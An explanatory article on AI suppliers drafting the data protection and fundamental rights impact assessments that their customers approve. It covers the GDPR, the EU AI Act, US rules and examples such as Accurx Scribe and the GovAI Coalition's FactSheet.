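# When the AI supplier drafts the risk assessment its customer approves

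## What is a supplier-drafted risk assessment?

A supplier-drafted risk assessment is an assessment of an AI system's risks that the organisation buying the system (the customer) approves as its own, although some or all of the text, answers or risk ratings came from the company selling it (the supplier). Data protection law usually calls the supplier the "processor" and the customer the "controller", while the EU's AI Act calls them the "provider" and the "deployer".

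Before a hospital uses software to write up consultations, or a ministry uses it to sort benefit claims, it often has to assess in writing how the system could affect people. For the hospital, a usable assessment draws on its own knowledge of its patients and staff. It also needs details that the supplier knows and the hospital does not, such as how the software stores audio and which subcontractors handle the data. Some suppliers therefore offer to write the first version.

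### Four kinds of assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the UK GDPR, require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a bought AI system is usually the customer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, put a standard form out for consultation in March 2026. In the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), the customer describes the processing, argues that it is necessary and proportionate, and scores each risk by likelihood and severity. It then scores the risks again, counting any safeguards it has decided to add, to find the residual risk. Finally, the customer chooses whether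 to abandon the project, consult the authority, go ahead as planned, or go ahead on stated conditions.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is broader, since it covers effects on people that may have little to do with their personal data. In Canada, the term refers specifically to a scored questionnaire that a federal department must complete before it uses an automated decision system. The score sets an impact level from I to IV, which determines how much checking, explanation and human involvement the department must arrange.

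Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 27 will require some customers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use such a system. These customers are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. In the assessment, the customer describes whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then uses the assessment to decide whether to use the system, and with what precautions.

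An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The developer or operator usually writes it before the system goes into service. It is written for whoever has to accept the system as safe enough, who may be a regulator, a customer or a senior manager. In English healthcare, the DCB0129 standard covers the manufacturer's clinical risk management, and a companion standard, DCB0160, covers that of the organisation using the product.

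### From sale to signature

A GP practice might want to buy Accurx Scribe, a British product that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. This would be an ordinary purchase, since Accurx reports that Scribe is live in over half of GP practices. The details vary between customers, but the same parties tend to handle the paperwork.

The supplier writes the first draft. Accurx tells practices that it cannot complete their data protection impact assessment for them, but that it has "filled in the key parts" of a template to help. Practices can request the template along with Accurx's DCB0129 clinical risk document. Someone at the practice then adds the practice's name, the number of patients and how it plans to inform them. In a larger organisation, a project team does this, and people from the supplier's side may also take part. NHS England's *Data Protection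 Impact Assessment Copilot Chat*, for a Microsoft chatbot, lists technical, security and information governance leads from the contractor Accenture among those who contributed to or reviewed it.

A data protection officer (DPO), who advises the organisation on data protection law, then reads the DPIA, and a clinical safety officer handles DCB0160. Neither has to work at the practice. Surrey Heartlands ICB, the NHS board that plans care in that part of England, issued a *GP Practice Data Protection Officer Advice Note* on Scribe that covers a whole list of practices. Accurx points out that a regional body or a network of practices may already have completed the DCB0160 assessment on the practice's behalf.

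Last, a manager approves the assessment. The EDPB's form calls for formal approval by a responsible official, such as a managing director or chief executive. It also keeps the DPO's advice separate from the customer's own work, with one entry for what the DPO recommended and another for what the customer did about it. Accurx's guidance on who should review what can undo that separation, because it gives the DPO the task of completing the DPIA. A DPO who does so then advises on a text that the supplier started and the DPO finished.

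### How much the supplier writes

A supplier may provide anything from a fact sheet to a complete assessment that the customer only has to sign. Its input can be divided into four levels: technical facts only, a template with the product's facts filled in, a full draft with risk ratings and safeguards, and a full draft that comes with the customer's policy or public notice.

Rapid Health (2025), another supplier to GP practices, provides only technical facts. Its 41-page pack contains a data flow map, a matrix of collected data and a system architecture diagram. The company tells practices that the pack is not a DPIA, but the pack is structured like one so that practices can copy the facts into their own. Each practice still has to decide what the facts mean for its patients.

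Accurx goes further. Accurx's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* keeps closely to the sample form of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Accurx leaves blank the customer's name, the officer's details and the volume of data. It fills in:

- the purpose of the product and the reason a DPIA is necessary;
- where the data comes from, who receives it and how long it stays (the software deletes audio once it has transcribed it, and keeps most other output for 30 days);
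- whether the data will include children's;
- known concerns about this type of processing, and current public worries about it.

Most of this is product fact that no practice could write unaided, but some of it is judgement, which a practice adopts as its own if it signs without editing. Accurx answers the question of whether patients would expect this use of their data by concluding that an organisation which informs them properly would "likely" be meeting their reasonable expectations. It marks the field on patients' control as one for the customer to fill in, but supplies a paragraph anyway. It also answers "What do you want to achieve?" for the practice, giving the aim as to "transform and enhance the quality of clinical consultations". After a frank list of seven known concerns, including false output and bias, Accurx states that it carried out thorough due diligence, in part to "maintain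 Accurx's reputation as a trusted supplier within healthcare".

Microsoft offers four templates for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), according to heise online's *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot*. Office 365 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, each have one template for companies and one for public bodies. The public-sector Copilot template, Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), contains instructions and sample answers written in the customer's voice. The first answer begins "We are a government organization that wants to purchase Microsoft 365 Copilot." Others describe how the product handles data, what staff will use it for in each program, and why the organisation wants it (to make civil servants more efficient). The customer enters the launch date, the author's name and the review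 date. Microsoft tells customers that they must add their own risk assessments, safeguards and approvals, and adapt the text to their own use. Adapting it matters because some of the sample wording would be odd coming from a ministry, such as the answer about data processors, which credits Microsoft 365 with "fostering a pro-competitive ecosystem".

A template can come from someone other than the seller. The health service in England publishes one for the same class of product as Scribe, *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA*, so practices don't have to start from scratch or rely on the seller's wording.

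Lending Agent Presenter's *DPIA template* is a clear example of a full draft, though from a much smaller supplier. Presenter is software that shows shoppers their finance options at the point of sale and records that they have read them. The supplier promises to leave the retailer's details open, including its business context and appetite for risk, but the template has only two placeholders, one for the volume of quotes and one for sign-off and review. The supplier has already argued that the processing is necessary and proportionate, picked a method for consulting customers, and listed seven risks, each with a severity, a likelihood, safeguards and a residual rating. Five of the residual ratings are "low". Of the other two, one is "low to medium" and one is "low", rising to "medium" if the retailer doesn't use single sign-on for staff who use the admin portal. The supplier does not anticipate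 any need to consult the regulator, but says the retailer may reach a different view.

Several of those ratings rest on things the supplier cannot observe. The supplier rates the chance of a link going to the wrong person as low because the sales assistant types the address under supervision and the shopper "typically reads the address back". Only the retailer can check whether its staff work that way. Three of the ten safeguards in the draft's register are the retailer's responsibility, so the residual ratings also depend on the retailer carrying them out. The supplier invites retailers to adapt the scoring to their own framework, but this takes real work, and the assessment already looks complete without it.

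Heidi Health's *Data Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), for another consultation scribe, lists Heidi Health in the box for the controller's name, which Accurx leaves empty. Heidi may have meant the document as its own assessment, for practices to consult rather than copy. A practice that filed it unchanged would hold an assessment in Heidi's name.

In the most extensive cases, the supplier drafts both the assessment and outward-facing text, such as the customer's policy on using the tool or the notice that tells people about it. One document can serve both purposes. Willington Medical Group's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) for Scribe, for example, addresses patients directly and explains in plain language what the practice records. Whoever drafts an assessment in this form also drafts what the public is told about the risks.

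### The conflict of interest

The supplier gains if the customer approves, because approval completes a sale or turns a trial into a contract. The customer has the legal duty to assess the risks properly and is accountable if the assessment is wrong. When the supplier drafts the assessment, the party with the most to gain from approval therefore writes the text that the customer must use to decide whether to approve.

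The approver is an imperfect counterweight. A legal duty is a reason for care, but the manager who signs may also have chosen the product, promised savings from it, or have staff asking when it will arrive. Drafter and approver then lean the same way. The patients, borrowers or claimants who would suffer the harm have no hand in the text unless the customer asks them. (The EDPB's form has a place for their views, and for the reasons if the customer did not seek them.)

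Commercial staff can take part in the drafting. Curistica's *Surgery Assist V5 Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), which the supplier X-on hosts on its website, went from first draft to release between 10 and 12 June 2025. Its required reviewers included a commercial director and a product director. Their involvement isn't improper, and they know the product and may well catch mistakes, but they also have an obvious interest in selling it.

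A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, so even an honest drafter can have one. All seven of Presenter's ratings may be right. Accurx volunteers the known failings of AI scribes, which a company trying to deceive its customers would be unlikely to do, and a supplier risks its own reputation if an incident discredits its draft. But an honest drafter still has to choose which risks to list, which alternatives to compare and what counts as "low". Presenter's supplier compares its default design with a tablet in the shop and a signed paper receipt. It mentions rival products only once, as tools in which handing a device to the shopper causes "a measurable share of vulnerability complaints", and gives no figure. The claim may be true, and the supplier may sincerely believe it, but a retailer comparing the market for itself would want to see the figure.

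### How far customers depend on suppliers

A customer can correct a supplier's draft only as far as it understands the product, and a growing share of the AI systems at UK financial firms comes from third parties. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth AI survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the sector's conduct regulator. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems in the survey, up from 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as high materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to the business, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

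Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied instead on vendor assurance and contracts. When asked about governance, 54% cited difficulty applying their usual model risk principles to vendor-supplied models. Vendor assurance has some value because it can include audits, certificates and financially backed warranties. But if the same vendor also drafts the risk assessment, a bank that relies on this assurance instead of its own knowledge would largely be checking the vendor's statements against other statements by the vendor. Banks are probably among the better-equipped customers, since a GP practice, for example, has no model risk team.

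These figures measure dependence on suppliers for systems and assurance, not how often the supplier wrote the risk assessment. A bank can rely heavily on vendor assurance and still write its entire risk assessment itself. The blog post *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that most of the DPIAs its writer comes across are either Microsoft's template without changes or in-house documents with key elements missing. This is one person's experience, and the post gives no separate rate for each group.

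## Who is legally responsible, and what may the supplier write?

The GDPR and the EU AI Act both make the customer, as the organisation using the system, responsible for the assessment, but neither forbids it to sign text the supplier drafted. The two laws differ in how far the customer may also rely on the supplier's conclusions. In the United States, Colorado passed a law requiring yearly impact assessments but repealed it before it took effect.

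### The customer's duty under the GDPR

The customer's duty to carry out a DPIA comes from Article 35 of the GDPR. (The UK GDPR has the same article numbers.) The DPIA must contain at least a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks, and the planned safeguards. These match the core of the EDPB's form. The customer must also ask its DPO for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives.

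The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set out regulators' reading of these duties in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP248. The guidelines are advice, not law, but the EDPB still lists them as a reference in its own 2026 form. They allow someone else, inside or outside the organisation, to carry out the DPIA, but the controller "remains ultimately accountable for that task". A supplier is someone outside the organisation, and the guidelines make no exception for suppliers.

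A DPIA is therefore not invalid just because the supplier drafted it. The customer has a legal problem if the document is wrong or empty, whoever wrote it. The Working Party expects a DPIA in any form to be a "genuine assessment of risks" that lets the controller act on them. A customer that skips a required DPIA, carries one out incorrectly, or fails to consult the regulator when it should can face a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. If a template states that all staff have been trained on the product, and a GP practice signs it although nobody there has been, the practice is responsible for that statement even though the supplier wrote it.

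A supplier can also have duties. If it and the customer decide together why and how to use the data, they are joint controllers, and their DPIA should set out who is responsible for which safeguards.

### What the supplier must contribute

Article 28(3)(f) requires a processor to help the controller with its DPIA, as far as the nature of the processing and the information the processor holds allow. The Working Party adds that the contract must define the processor's role and that the processor should provide any necessary information.

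None of this obliges a supplier to produce a draft, let alone a risk rating. Rapid Health's pack of technical facts, which leaves all the judgements to the practice, looks like the kind of help the article refers to. Lending Agent Presenter's finished assessment goes well beyond that. The law also allows suppliers to do more than Accurx, which provides a part-filled template. Under the 2017 guidelines, a practice could ask an outsider to carry out the whole assessment.

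The duty to assist binds processors, so it doesn't cover a company that sells software to run entirely on the customer's own computers and never handles the customer's data. The Working Party says only that such a company should share useful information. It also accepts that suppliers may protect trade secrets and avoid disclosing security weaknesses. For instance, a customer may need to know how often a model makes mistakes with certain accents, but the supplier may regard its test results as confidential. The customer would do better to settle access to those results in the contract, before the DPIA begins.

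### When the supplier has assessed its own product

Under the guidelines, a supplier's DPIA can be useful for assessing a technology product that many controllers will use for different purposes. The Working Party gives the example of smart meters, which manufacturers sell to utility companies. The utility must still carry out its own DPIA for its specific use of the meters, but this "can be informed by" the manufacturer's, if appropriate.

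In the smart meter case, the manufacturer can assess how the meter encrypts its readings and how often it sends them, but not what a utility will do with the readings, such as using them to spot customers who may fall behind on their bills. The supplier of a consultation scribe can likewise establish once, for every practice, that the software deletes the audio after transcription. But it can't know whether the receptionists tell patients about the recording, how many patients speak through an interpreter, or whether a tired doctor reads the note before saving it. These things affect how likely and how serious the harm is, so one set of ratings can't be right for every practice. The customer can use the supplier's facts about the product, but it has to check the ratings against its own circumstances.

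Article 35(1) allows a single DPIA for a set of similar operations, but a supplier's template does not qualify merely because its customers all use the same software. The operations must be similar in nature, scope, context, purpose and risks. The Working Party gives the examples of several local councils that each set up a similar CCTV system, and of a railway operator that covers the cameras in all its stations with one DPIA. Separate organisations that share a DPIA should also share or publish it, put its safeguards into practice, and justify using one assessment for all of them. A group of GP practices that use a scribe in the same way could probably meet these conditions, but a practice that copies a supplier's template without explaining why the two situations match would not.

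### Who has to check a DPIA

The DPO's advice is the only second opinion the GDPR requires, and only for organisations that have a DPO. The customer must record the advice but doesn't have to follow it. The Working Party also recommends consulting independent experts, such as lawyers, security specialists and sociologists, "where appropriate". This recommendation is much weaker than Canada's rule, which requires federal departments to get an expert peer review for any system at impact level II or above.

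Under Article 36, the customer must consult the data protection authority, and give it the full DPIA, only if high risk remains after the planned safeguards. The Working Party gives examples of residual risks that are too high to accept. One is harm that people may be unable to overcome, such as a threat to life, the loss of a job or financial ruin. Another is harm that seems bound to happen, for example because nobody has fixed a well-known security flaw. If the customer concludes that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, it can go ahead without consulting the authority.

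The residual rating therefore determines whether the regulator sees the assessment before launch. A supplier that drafts this rating also drafts the case for not consulting the regulator. Presenter's supplier drafts both, so a retailer that disagreed with that case would first have to overturn the supplier's ratings.

The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish a DPIA. The Working Party encourages controllers, particularly public authorities, to publish at least a summary, but accepts that this may be just a statement that a DPIA took place. A supervisory authority can ask for the full document later. But ordinarily, a supplier's low risk ratings can go from its template into the customer's files without anyone outside the two organisations reading them.

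After approving the DPIA, the customer must still review it at least when the risk changes, for example because a new technology comes into use or the data serves a new purpose. With a bought AI system, the supplier often makes the change, by adding a feature or replacing the underlying model. The customer has to find out about the change and judge whether the old assessment still holds, so a contract that requires the supplier to give advance notice would be useful.

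### What the EDPB's 2026 form adds

The European Data Protection Board's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a draft form with fields for many of these duties. It has a row for every processor and sub-processor, where the customer defines that company's obligations and tasks. A practice with an AI scribe would list the supplier there, along with any company that hosts the audio or runs the language model for it. The customer fills in these rows, and the supplier provides the information. Customers can still choose their own method of assessing risk and use the form only to record the results.

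The European Data Protection Board's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) also instructs the customer to identify the team that conducted the assessment, with the option of showing who was responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. A supplier's employee who drafted the risk ratings belongs on that list. But the form has no box for who wrote which part, so a customer could fill it in correctly and a reader would still not know that the ratings came from the supplier.

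Other boxes are hard to fill from a supplier's draft alone. The customer must state what it left out of the assessment and why. It must give evidence that the processing works well enough for its purpose and is the least intrusive option, for example by comparing alternatives. It must also explain what level of risk it accepts and discuss whether each risk is acceptable. The EDPB notes that a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is, so a supplier can't show that a risk is acceptable just by arguing that it is unlikely.

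The form also labels each safeguard "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented", and the last label requires evidence that the safeguard works in live use. In Presenter's draft, the retailer would have to mark its own share of the safeguards as planned until its staff were carrying them out, and a "low" residual rating that depended on them would be a forecast.

The approver has less to do, and giving reasons for the decision is optional on the EDPB form. An official could therefore comply fully with the form and approve a supplier's draft without writing a sentence of their own. That seems a weakness, since even a short explanation would show whether the official understood the risks they were accepting.

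### The AI Act's rule on relying on the supplier

The AI Act makes suppliers of high-risk systems do more of the preparatory work. Before selling such a system, the supplier must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 13, the supplier must also give customers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and limits, and the human oversight it needs. Under Article 26(9), customers use this information in any DPIA they have to do. The supplier must provide the instructions even if it never handles personal data, which closes part of the gap in the GDPR for high-risk systems.

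The supplier also decides what the system is officially for. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the supplier intends, as described in its instructions, technical documents and sales material (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A customer's FRIA begins from that purpose, because under Article 27(1) the customer must describe how it will use the system in line with it, and for how long and how often.

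The supplier can contribute most to the parts of the FRIA on risk and human oversight. The customer must take the supplier's Article 13 information into account when identifying possible harms, and must describe human oversight according to the supplier's instructions. The other parts, including how people can complain, mainly concern the customer's organisation and the people it serves.

Under Article 27(2), the duty applies to the first use of a system, and "in similar cases" the customer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing impact assessment that the supplier carried out. This goes further than the 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, which allow a supplier's assessment to inform the customer's own.

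Suppose a city buys a system that ranks benefit claims for extra checks, and the supplier has already assessed the same system for another city. If both cities use it in the same way, the buyer could save a lot of work by reusing the analysis of what kinds of mistake the system makes, which groups it wrongly flags more often, and what a delayed payment does to a household. But the first city might have used the ranking only to choose files for a caseworker to read, while the buyer plans to suspend payments automatically when the system flags a claim, which is much riskier for claimants even though the software is identical. The buyer therefore has to complete the part of the assessment that describes its own use before it can tell whether the cases are similar enough to reuse the rest.

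Article 27 doesn't define "similar". The more convincing, narrower reading is that a supplier's general assessment can't serve as a customer's whole FRIA. Article 27(1) requires the FRIA to cover the customer's own processes, the people affected in its specific context, and its complaint procedures, which a general assessment can't contain. A supplier could argue for a broader reading, in which any two customers who buy the same product for the same intended purpose are in similar cases, so one assessment could serve the whole market. The wording gives this some support, since the supplier's assessment doesn't have to be a FRIA. Authorities have not yet had to choose between the readings, because the duty does not yet apply.

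Even on the narrow reading, the shortcut has few conditions. The customer must update the information if it considers that any part has changed or gone out of date. But the supplier's assessment doesn't need an independent check, and the customer doesn't have to publish it or explain why it considers the cases similar. The Working Party asks for more when several controllers share a DPIA.

Relying on a supplier under the AI Act doesn't reduce the customer's duties under the GDPR, because the Act's Article 2(7) leaves data protection law intact. If the city's system also uses claimants' personal data in a way that poses a high risk to them, the city still needs its own DPIA for that use.

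Since July 2026, an amended Article 27(4) has allowed a customer whose DPIA already meets some of the FRIA duties to refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them in. The article previously provided that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The change spares customers from writing the same description twice, but it also gives supplier-drafted text another way into the FRIA. A customer can sign a supplier's draft as its own DPIA and then use parts of it in the FRIA, without asking whether it is in a "similar case".

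After the assessment, the AI Act requires the customer to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products, and send it the completed official template, except in certain urgent cases. The GDPR has no such requirement for DPIAs that rate the residual risk as low. But Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment, or the customer to wait for a reply. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, found the article's scope limited and its procedural safeguards minimal, and called for active public participation in FRIAs.

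### When the AI Act duties begin

Customers were due to start doing FRIAs on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that score credit or assess benefit claims. It is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

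Only the December 2027 date applies to FRIAs, because Article 27 covers systems that are high-risk by use, except those that help run critical infrastructure. The Omnibus replaced only paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article, so the rule on relying on a supplier's assessment is unchanged from the original Act.

The FRIA template is not final yet. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that must produce it, released a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and comes with a draft notice that explains how the customer's duty relates to the supplier's. The AI Office invited customers to test the form on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, customers will have to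 use it, and an online version should make it easier to fill in. The final version could still limit customers' reliance on a supplier's assessment in practice, for example by asking them to explain why their case is similar.

### The United States

The main guidance for US federal agencies is in two 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget. M-25-21 makes the agency responsible for completing an impact assessment before it uses high-impact AI, and M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. As in Europe, the organisation that uses the system is responsible for the assessment.

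Colorado tried to extend such duties to private companies. Its 2024 AI Act would have required customers to run a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year, and both suppliers and customers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers delayed the start to 30 June 2026. A working group set up by the governor then proposed a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the 2024 Act will never take effect and that the new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

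Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it leaves transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping duties for companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that people must be told when AI plays a part in decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions adds that suppliers must provide technical documentation and that consumers must be given an explanation of adverse outcomes.

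A Colorado employer that buys a hiring tool will therefore have no impact assessment to sign under this law. The repeal may do little harm where customers would have signed a supplier's template without reading it. But an employer that would have done the assessment properly now has less reason to, and the supplier's documentation may be its only written account of the risks.

### The rules compared

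| Regime | Who must sign? | What must the supplier provide? | May the supplier draft? | Must anyone independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR: DPIA | The customer is accountable. The EDPB draft form calls for approval by a responsible official. | Help and necessary information, if it is a processor | Yes, but the customer must assess its own specific use. | No outside check in ordinary cases. The DPO, if there is one, must advise, and the customer must consult the regulator if residual risk is high. |
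| EU AI Act: FRIA, from 2 December 2027 | The customer performs it and notifies the authority. Article 27 names no signatory. | Instructions for use under Article 13 | Yes. In similar cases the customer may rely on the supplier's existing assessment. | No. The authority receives the results but doesn't have to approve them. |
| US federal agencies: high-impact AI | The agency is responsible for the impact assessment. | Depends largely on the contract | The agency remains responsible, whoever drafts. | Depends on the agency's review under M-25-21 |
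| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody, because the law requires no impact assessment. | Technical documentation | Yes, if the customer chooses to do an assessment. | No |

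## Why do customers let the supplier draft?

Customers let suppliers draft the risk assessment mainly because the supplier already has the information, and many customers have nobody with the time or training to gather it. A primary school that buys an AI reading tutor can't inspect its training data. It also can't see how the tutor did in tests or which cloud company stores the children's recordings unless the supplier tells it. A supplier's draft can give the school all this information in the form it has to file anyway.

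### What the supplier can find out

Another company, Tandem Health, supplies the technology behind Accurx Scribe. In its template, Accurx describes how it checked Tandem's security certificates, data handling and method of turning audio into summaries. Accurx can also audit Tandem under its contract, and the company that provides the language model has agreed not to store or reuse what patients say. A single practice would have little hope of getting these answers or terms on its own.

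Some customers don't know what to ask or how to judge the answers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) presents interviews with staff of seven US local governments. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, and the subject never came up with the vendor. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for an R-squared value (a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data) but being unable to tell whether the answer was good. A supplier that drafts conscientiously can point out the risk of false answers without being asked and explain what its test scores mean.

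GP practices are also short of people to do the paperwork. Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), from the committee that represents GPs in Essex, lists what a practice must do before it uses a scribe: complete a DPIA and its own clinical safety case, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan, and make sure that the supplier has completed DCB0129. If a practice has no clinical safety officer, Accurx offers free training for someone to become one. This helps, but the supplier may then have trained the person who checks its product.

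### One draft for many customers

If every practice that uses Scribe investigated it separately, they would ask the company the same questions thousands of times, and some would record the wrong answer. The supplier can instead have its engineers and lawyers prepare one careful account, which would be cheaper and more consistent. The law firm Fieldfisher suggests that AI developers might keep "ready-made" DPIAs for customers to use or take information from, to standardise the process.

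A supplier can also correct a mistake for all its customers by changing the master copy, but the correction doesn't automatically reach copies they have already signed. Accurx's template and its website, for example, differ on what happens to Scribe's output after 30 days. According to the template, Accurx keeps a very small fraction that clinicians have substantially edited, in effectively anonymised form, for clinical safety purposes. According to its governance page, Accurx keeps a small statistical sample to test changes to the AI model's instructions, and protects it as if patients were still identifiable. A practice with the template on file would have to notice the difference or hear about it from Accurx. Shared advice has the same problem, which is presumably why Surrey Heartlands' *GP DPO Advice Note Accurx Scribe AI* applies only to the version reviewed.

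The savings come from writing the account once, and someone other than the seller can write it. A public body's shared template can save much of the same work, although whoever writes it would still need facts from the supplier.

### What suppliers argue

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. Its *Impact Assessments* supports laws that would require both suppliers and customers to assess high-risk AI. The supplier would cover the system's intended purpose, known limitations, training data and testing before sale. The customer would cover its own purpose for the system, how it notifies the people affected and how it monitors the system in use. Both would list the serious risks they know of and what they have done about them.

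BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) defends companies' own assessments against proposals to require outside audits. A company's staff may already know the product well, and they can examine it without giving outsiders trade secrets or personal data. Small firms can use the staff they have instead of paying an auditor. BSA also points out that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time, though the agency favoured outside checks for high-risk uses.

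These are reasonable arguments for a supplier assessing its own system. They give much less support to a supplier assessing its customer's use of that system, which BSA itself has argued suppliers know little about. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026) is a letter opposing a Maryland bill that would have made companies strictly liable for harm from chatbots. In it, BSA argues that a developer can describe its training data but generally has no insight into how a customer uses the system after buying it. The customer is better placed to know about human oversight, complaints and the real-world conditions that affect performance.

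BSA has an interest in this division of roles because it leaves suppliers with less liability. But if suppliers see too little of a customer's use to be held responsible for the harm, they also see too little to rate the risk of that harm.

### A form that customers designed

The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public agencies, has an AI FactSheet for suppliers to fill in, which lets an agency collect a supplier's knowledge without having the supplier write the whole assessment. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city of San José found in 2023 that companies were hesitant to answer its questions about privacy and data use, and other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November, and the coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024.

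The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks the supplier for:

- the system's purpose, intended field of use, inputs and outputs;
- the training data, whether the supplier obtained all of it legally, and the test data;
- the type of model, how often it changes, and whether customers can stay on an older version;
- performance measures with current results, known biases, and how the system handles unusual cases;
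- the conditions in which it works well or badly, and the errors it can make;
- how it explains its output, and which laws and data protection standards are relevant.

Another set of questions is titled "Impact Assessment Questionnaire", although it covers much less than an impact assessment. The supplier explains how people can monitor the system, correct its output and report problems, and how it manages bias and accessibility. It also states whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study. The form has no questions about whether the agency needs the system, how likely or severe a harm would be, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

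The agency has to work those things out for itself. Under the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), it does its own review of every new technology purchase that involves AI. Under the Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the procurement officer requires the FactSheet, and the agency's chief AI officer or equivalent reviews it. A model contract clause also obliges the supplier to keep the FactSheet up to date. In a supplier-designed draft such as Lending Agent Presenter's, the supplier chooses both the questions and the answers, so it can leave out an awkward question about when the product fails.

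Suppliers benefit from the common form too, since they can prepare one set of answers for hundreds of agencies. Even so, the GovAI Coalition (2025) counted just over 50 completed FactSheets in August 2025, when it had more than 850 member agencies. It had aimed for 200 by that March. California has its own form for companies bidding for state contracts, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024).

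The completed FactSheets are often disappointing. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 of them on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who sell AI to governments or work for public agencies. The suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One supplier, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. A police department or planning office can't tell from that figure how many errors the reports contain.

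The interviews suggest that suppliers left gaps because they saw the FactSheet partly as advertising and worried that competitors would read it. The coalition makes many of the forms public, and agencies may have to release others under freedom of information law. Some suppliers also lacked the facts because they had built their product on another company's model. An agency could easily spot the gaps by comparing each question with its answer, but the form couldn't make suppliers fill them. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and combining it with tests, pilots or independent audits.

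### Sorting the contents of an assessment

An assessment contains facts about the system, facts about the customer and judgements between competing interests. The supplier usually knows the system best. Only the customer knows why it wants the system, whom it serves, what alternatives it has, how its staff work and what someone can do if something goes wrong. More information doesn't settle the judgements, so someone has to decide whether the system is necessary, whether its effects on people are proportionate to the benefit, and how much residual risk is acceptable.

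The table applies this sorting to an AI scribe in a GP practice and shows how Accurx's template deals with each item.

| Question | Type | Accurx's template |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the software keep audio and notes? | System fact | Answered: it deletes audio after transcription and keeps most other output for 30 days |
| Which other companies handle the data? | System fact | Answered, with Tandem named and a link to a fuller list |
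| Does the AI model learn from consultations? | System fact | Answered: no, and the contract forbids it |
| How accurate are the transcripts? | System fact | At least as accurate as human transcribers, but with no error rate |
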